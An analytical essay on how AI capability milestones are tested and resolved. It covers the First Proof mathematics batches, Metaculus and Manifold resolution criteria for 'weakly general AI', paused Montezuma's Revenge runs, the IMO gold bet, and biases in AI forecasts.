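In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own unpublished research, all of which they had already solved. They posted encrypted answers online for release a week later. Anyone could try the questions in the meantime, but there was no grading scheme, and participants ran their own tests.

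The encryption kept the answers from leaking but did not limit the other choices. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI says it used an internal model that was still in training, and that the model solved more of the problems as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. They asked the model to clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, and withdrew its claim to another after reading the official commentary. It disclosed all of this voluntarily and acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Still, a score of "five out of ten" under these conditions is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

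The organisers had much the same reaction. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, they found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and in some cases couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter design, which the third batch largely kept:

| | First batch (February) | Second batch (June) | Third batch (October) |
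|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Models allowed | Any | Public models only | Public models only |
| Attempts | No limit | One per problem, 24 hours in total | One per problem, 24 hours in total |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three experts per solution, blind | Two or three experts per solution, blind, with negative marks for wrong answers |
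| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |

To enter the second batch, a team had to let First Proof publish all the output, logs and code on 10 June. This requirement replaces the journal's promise to publish, and it applies to companies as well as academics. The timetable also solves most of the speed problem. First Proof announced the batch in March and spent about eleven weeks preparing, but a model only had to be public by 28 May, 13 days before the results came out.

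The mathematicians who supplied the problems also registered statements about how hard and how novel their solutions were. Richard Schwartz adapted a problem from his published theorem about paper Möbius bands. He wrote beforehand that an AI would have to find its own proof or translate his into a different setting, and that a correct solution unlike his would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Because of the statement, nobody could sensibly present these solutions as original discoveries, and Schwartz couldn't decide afterwards that the problem had been easy.

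First Proof (2026) published the third batch's results on 14 October, the date it had announced. ProofCouncil, an academic harness that calls several companies' models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the academic harness MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), solved none. Anthropic had supplied Siege itself, and its weak result was published under rules the company had accepted in advance.

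Some choice remains in how to report the results. At least one system solved each problem, so a headline could truthfully give the score as ten, nine or seven out of ten. Siege solved three of the ten problems, or three of the five it attempted, because it declined to submit the other five. First Proof also says that frontier systems improved, since ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. But the problems and the grading were different, and on two sets of ten, a rise from five to seven is about one standard error.

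The choice of problems affects the scores too. Before the second batch, the contributors tried their problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. A score of 70% on these is therefore more impressive than 70% on whatever mathematicians happen to be working on, although the page limit makes it less impressive. Minor revisions counted as a pass, and some referees asked how to distinguish them from major ones. The editors told them to ask whether they would trust an expert to fix the gap without checking the correction. This rule is sensible, and the referees didn't know whose solution they were grading.

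First Proof has no equivalent of independent stage 1 reviewers for its method. The organisers wrote the rules after learning from the open trial in February, and outside experts checked the human solutions. First Proof also takes unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests, though it doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors.

The more serious gap is that a company can stay away if it expects to do badly, and the rules exclude unreleased models. Neither OpenAI's February model nor the models that won olympiad gold in 2025 could have entered the later batches. Companies often make their boldest claims about unreleased models, months before anyone else can run them.

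## Deciding when a forecast has come true

First Proof's organisers can promise results on a fixed date because they run the tests. People who write forecast questions rarely run tests themselves, so they wait for someone to claim a milestone and then decide whether the claim counts.

### How a question resolves

A forecast question has a headline, such as "When will an AI win an olympiad gold medal?", and resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when the forecast has come true. Forecasters give a probability, a date or a score. When something relevant happens, a resolver compares the evidence with the criteria and records an outcome, which the site uses to score the forecasters. Staff usually resolve questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the question's writer usually does.

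The resolver's choices come on top of the tester's. Suppose a model averages 73% on an exam in the long run, with a standard deviation of two points, and a question asks whether it will score 75%. The criteria don't specify whether answers lost to technical errors count as wrong, and leaving them out adds two points. These are the chances of a Yes (all figures invented):

| | Errors count as wrong | Errors left out |
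|---|---|---|
| One planned run | 16% | 50% |
| Best of five runs | 58% | 97% |

A forecaster who said 16% was right about the model but will probably still lose if the tester reports the best run and the resolver is generous, even if neither of them cheats.

Questions about the *first* success are especially likely to be resolved wrongly, because every attempt is another chance of a false pass. If 100 people test systems that aren't good enough, and each test independently has a 1% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one is 63%.

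### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users for a date, and about 1,800 people have since given one. The criteria, as reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), require a system to pass four tests:

| Test | Threshold | What the resolver has to decide |
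|---|---|---|
| Turing test | "Reliably" pass one of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | How long the chats last, how expert the judges are, and how often is "reliably" |
| Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | 90% | Which version of the test is robust enough |
| SAT mathematics, from a US college entrance exam | 75th percentile, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | How anyone outside the company could count the exams |
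| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn the game and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play, using only the screen and standard controls | What counts as learning, and as an hour |

The limit on SAT exams in the training data may be the strictest condition. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten, so a resolver who reads the condition literally could reject every frontier model, however good it is at mathematics. In the Turing test, judges could identify the model by asking for something its company's policies forbid and watching for a refusal. Metaculus administrators have said they expect adversarial, reasonably well-informed judges, who would probably think of this.

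One "unified" system has to pass all four tests, because Anthony wanted to rule out a bundle of specialised programs. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress while playing the game. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the tests as met in February 2026, but by three different models. A newer model can probably do whatever the older ones did, but someone still has to test it. The resolver would also have to decide whether a model is still one system if it takes the exam in one harness and plays the game in another.

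A direct demonstration resolves the question, and so does a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote. The resolution date is the first day anyone publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a vote in 2027 could date weakly general AI to 2026.

Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" didn't refer to the four tests, so it is not such a statement. The word AGI once mattered legally in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but according to the report quoted by Siegler, Brockman said it no longer triggers anything in the contract. A question about what a company announces is much easier to resolve. Metaculus users also forecast whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release, and that question resolved No without anyone having to define AGI.

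In late October 2025, the estimated date for weakly general AI was 17 October 2027. By June 2026, it was 23 June 2028. The milestone was about two years away both times, although models had improved a great deal in between. Forecasters may have doubted that anyone would run all four tests in a way that counts toward resolving the question. The question was still open in a Metaculus listing from the second half of 2026, with a median of 3 September 2027 and the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029.

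### Astra plays Montezuma's Revenge

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug had GPT-6 Astra play Montezuma's Revenge, with the game paused while the model computed its next moves. The criteria don't address pauses. They allow "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play", which can mean either the time the game was running or the total time including pauses.

Wall-clock time and playing time differed widely in a similar run. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra finish Portal, a 3D puzzle game. The software froze the game whenever Astra was thinking. The run took about 24 hours, but the video without the pauses lasts about two. At that rate, 100 hours of wall-clock time would give a model about eight hours of play.

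Counting only game time fits the wording better. The phrase "the equivalent of" would be pointless if the system had to play at normal speed, and agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never do. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. Policy-based Go-Explore, the version that worked without resets, trained on 12 billion frames, or about 55,600 hours of play. The limit was therefore a demanding test of how quickly a system learns, and pausing the game doesn't make the test easier.

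Pausing does make the game easier. A person has to time the jump over a skull as it rolls, and the original console had no pause button. Anthony describes the tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", who would be playing in real time.

The pause is only one of the points on which a paused run could pass or fail:

| Words in the criteria | Generous reading | Strict reading |
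|---|---|---|
| "learn" | The system plays well, whatever it knew before | The system starts without knowing the game |
| "just visual inputs" | Screenshots, plus some help from the harness in reading them | Screenshots only |
| "explore all 24 rooms" | Over several games | In a single game |
| "less than 100 hours" | Game time in the successful run | Game time in every run, including failed ones |

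CozyBlaze's harness gave Astra the player's position as well as screenshots, so the same set-up would fail the strict reading of "visual inputs". A video of Astra entering all 24 rooms would not settle the matter without a description of the harness and a list of earlier attempts. Astra would also have to take the other three tests.

"Learn" is the hardest word to apply to a language model. Anthony wrote it when game-playing agents started with no knowledge of the game, but a model trained on the web has probably read guides to it. The web also has complete solutions, such as *Submission #6398*, in which Lobsterzelda describes a run planned with software tools that finishes all three levels in three minutes. Anyone who copied that run would finish the game but skip many of the rooms, so finishing the game and exploring it are separate achievements.

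Language models began playing this game recently. In January 2025, koratkar (2025) had Operator, OpenAI's first computer-use agent, play a simplified version of the first level with a little human help. Operator struggled mainly because it couldn't see the screen well. Krug's run came about 20 months later.

### Older questions about the same game

In January 2021, Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asked for the highest score on the game a year later by any machine-learning model "un-augmented with domain knowledge". The question resolved at 43,791, below the median forecast of about 81,000 and within the lowest quarter of the forecast, which covered scores up to about 46,770.

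The forecasting question resolved to Go-Explore's score without hand-coded information, as reported in the 2021 paper. With that information, Go-Explore averaged 1,731,645, so the phrase "un-augmented with domain knowledge" in the question lowered the answer by a factor of 40. Forecasters had given a 12.8% chance to a score above 1.5 million, which would have been the outcome without that phrase. If the question had also ruled out the use of saved states, neither score would have counted.

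Another Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), has a limit of 30 minutes. In November 2025 its estimate was 29 April 2026, almost 18 months before the estimate for weakly general AI, even though its time limit is 200 times shorter. The three other tests in the weakly general AI question could explain the difference. So could a difference in who made the forecasts, since only 62 people had answered the 30-minute question.

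### The olympiad bet

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but OpenAI had arranged its own grading, while the contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that checks public predictions, counts "IMO gold medal" as a hit and cites Google's score. Google's result spared resolvers the difficult decision of whether to accept OpenAI's report of its own score, which was all they had for the two days before Google's announcement.

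Two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had disagreed years earlier about how suddenly AI would advance, and used the International Math Olympiad to compare their views. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* lists the probability each gave to an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 under the contest's time controls, which was under 8% for Christiano and over 16% for Yudkowsky. The market was to resolve Yes if either acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano's acknowledgment would be stronger evidence, since he would be conceding a point to his opponent.

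The time limits could easily have decided the bet. DeepMind's 2024 system scored 28 points, one short of gold, after computing for two to three days. With one more point, it would have reached a gold-medal score, but that score would not have counted because the system exceeded the time limits.

Whether the forecast came true also depended on the threshold. Christiano originally gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, then 8% to one winning a gold medal. The 2025 models won gold without solving problem 6, the hardest that year, so they met his second threshold but not his first.

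Traders also argued about timing. One thought it fair to test a new model on the most recent olympiad after the event, as long as the model hadn't seen the questions. This would have given developers five more months and as many private attempts as they liked. Another trader pointed out that Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which arguably allows a later test.

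Yudkowsky gave the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should shift the odds toward Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. That is useful evidence, but weaker than the attention to the result suggested. It would take several such bets to settle an argument about the speed of AI progress.

### Headlines and fine print

Critics of the "weakly general AI" question complain that people quote its date as a forecast of AGI when it is really a forecast of four odd tests. It isn't clear how many of the forecasters have read the criteria. The same worry applies to Metaculus' harder question about general AI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders gave a 76% chance that whatever resolves the question won't deserve to be called general AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains more generally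 that prediction sites keep catching people out with their resolution criteria.

Looser wording also causes problems. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depends on whether "industry experts" agree that it has been reached. One trader objected that such experts are biased. Another bet on No because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements, though industry experts would not have to apply either. In Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a trader pointed out that the criteria for the site's main AGI market were still a draft, which its author might change to suit the spirit of the question.

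Someone who changes the criteria to match their spirit usually knows by then what AI can do, so even a reasonable-sounding change makes the rules depend on the data, which is the problem Gelman and Loken describe. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini notes that confident people tend to make vague claims, such as "AIs can never reason", because events could refute an exact one. If the question is vague, an optimist can call Astra AGI, a sceptic can call it a clever puzzle solver, and both can believe that they predicted it. Exact criteria are the only check on this hindsight, even when they match the headline poorly.

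The mismatch is also easier to fix than the hindsight, because an author can change the headline to the less exciting but accurate "When will one system pass these four tests?"

### Criteria that cover the test conditions

Some forecasting questions already specify much of what a tester could vary. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* concerns RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts have also done. The AI's computing may not cost more than a person's wages for the same task, and whoever resolves the question can adjust or disqualify scores if the model trained on the tasks. Picking the best of *k* attempts is allowed, because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked.

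*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecasts that an AI will play Pokémon, or a game about as difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The forecast rules out special training and any harness that gives more help than the one in Claude Plays Pokémon, a public experiment by Anthropic, but it does not define "as well as". Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and whoever resolves the forecast would have to decide whether such a slow win counts as playing as well as a ten-year-old.

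Authors who leave such details out end up adding them under pressure. Manifold's *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer*, another question about Pokémon, added two rules in April 2025. A run would fail if a person pressed a button or told the model to take a specific action, but changing the prompt during a run was allowed. Both rules are sensible, but they were added when the market was already open and traders were asking whether the model was really playing alone.

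A better version of the Montezuma's Revenge test could look like this:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Game | The original Atari game in a public emulator, with sticky actions (25%) in practice and testing |
| Goal | Enter all 24 rooms of the first level at least once during a run |
| Input | Screen images only. No position, room number or other data from the emulator |
| Controls | Joystick commands. No saved states or rewinding |
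| Time | At most 21.6 million frames per run, including practice. The game may pause while the system thinks, and the tester reports the total time and cost |
| Harness | General-purpose software that any customer can use, with nothing written for this game |
| Help | General training data may include guides to the game. No maps, walkthroughs or recordings in the prompt, and no extra training on the game |
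| Attempts | Three runs, each starting without notes from earlier ones. At least two must succeed |
| Human reference | Ten adults who have never played get five hours each under the same rules. The tester publishes their results, but they don't affect the outcome |
| Date | The day the third run ends |

Most of these rules have reasonable alternatives. A test of reflexes should ban pauses, and a test of discovery should exclude models that have read about the game, though every current model may have done so. But if the rules are set in advance, Krug or anyone else can tell before starting whether a run would count.

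Requiring two successes in three runs, rather than one, makes an unreliable system much less likely to pass. A system that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of at least one success in three, but a 22% chance of at least two. A system that succeeds in 90% of runs still has a 97% chance of at least two.

Detailed rules can keep a question open for years after the capability exists. A commenter on Manifold's *When will an AI figure out how to beat Factorio?*, about a game of building factories, expects that any team working without the market's rules in mind will break them, so its success won't count.

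### A share of the set-ups

One way to avoid choosing a single set-up is to list several and let the question resolve to the share that reach the threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 6 of 12 combinations of harness and effort, so a question with those 12 on its list would resolve to 50%. If *f* is the share and *p* the forecast, the site can use the penalty

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*²,

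which is smallest when *p* = *f*. Forecasters then do best by giving the share that they expect.

Partial resolution has a precedent. If no test gives a clear answer by the deadline, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* resolves to its author's credence that an existing AI could win after one engineer had worked on it for four months. The author promised not to bet, which removes one motive for bias. But forecasters still have to predict one person's opinion, so counting set-ups from a published list is more objective.

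A forecast of the share of test set-ups that will pass is harder to interpret than a plain probability. Someone who is sure that half the set-ups will pass should answer 50%, and so should someone who thinks it equally likely that all or none will. For a question about dates, the question's author can avoid this problem by resolving the question to the first day on which at least half of the set-ups pass. The author still has to fix the list of set-ups before anyone sees results, and should include only those that test the same claim.

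### Ruling before the result

Anthony's panel of three votes only after someone has claimed success, when its members already know which system would get the credit. A panel could instead rule on the test conditions first, as reviewers of a registered report do. A tester would submit a plan, the panel would say whether success under those conditions would count, and the tester would then run the test and publish the result.

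Some forecasting questions rely on people's judgment to decide the outcome. According to Longterm Wiki, a single demonstration can settle one of the tests in Metaculus' harder question about general AI if the administrators judge the test to be well designed. *Long list of AI questions* leaves some of its answers to the best estimate of a "resolution council". The administrators or the council could publish their standards before there is a result to judge.

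Testers don't have to ask the panel for a ruling, and most will never have heard of the question, so the panel can publish general rulings, such as "pauses are allowed", without waiting for a plan. It can also pay for the test itself, at a price that seems reasonable for settling a question that has attracted 682 comments. CozyBlaze's run of Portal would have cost $571 at OpenAI's listed prices. At the same cost per hour of play, a run on Montezuma's Revenge would cost about $29,000 if it used all 100 hours and about $1,400 if it finished in five.

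### How far a date can move

When scores rise quickly, a more generous test brings a milestone forward only slightly. Astra passed 80% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 with the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 had passed 80% on the standard harness by November. Using the Provider Adapter instead of the standard harness raised Astra's score by more than 35 points but brought the milestone forward by only about two months, or roughly one generation of models.

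Progress on Montezuma's Revenge was much slower, so the test conditions had a far larger effect on when a milestone was reached. Go-Explore passed 100,000 points in 2018 using hand-coded information, but the record without such information was still 43,791 in January 2022. Allowing hand-coded information therefore made the date of a 100,000-point milestone more than three years earlier.

Forecasters' errors have recently been much larger than two months. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted a top score of 32% on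 FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most people expected, and models reached 94% by September. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports the same bias in an earlier round of benchmark forecasts, where the true scores were far above what forecasters thought likely.

Inflated milestone claims make progress look faster than it is, so they could produce some of this pattern, but not all of it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. The choice of prompt or harness doesn't affect that figure. On FrontierMath, a favourable set-up would have to add 62 points to account for Todd's error. Changing the harness did add that much to one of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, but only because the standard harness discarded information the model needed.

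By August 2026, only one of AI Forecast Ledger's five settled forecasts had come true, and the other four had predicted too much. This appears to contradict Todd, but the site picks the most prominent predictions, and three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies, a group Todd also found too optimistic. Some of the verdicts depend heavily on the resolver's judgment. For example, the site ruled that AI agents did not "join the workforce" in 2025, which a company using them that year could dispute.

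For anyone who wants to know roughly when AI will be able to do something, underestimating the pace has lately been a bigger risk than believing an inflated claim. Inflated claims matter more when a forecast has a deadline, because a small difference in timing can change the answer. For example, a question asking whether an AI would score 80% on ARC-AGI-3 before October 2026 would have resolved Yes with the Provider Adapter and No with the standard harness, so a forecaster who was only two months off could have been completely wrong.
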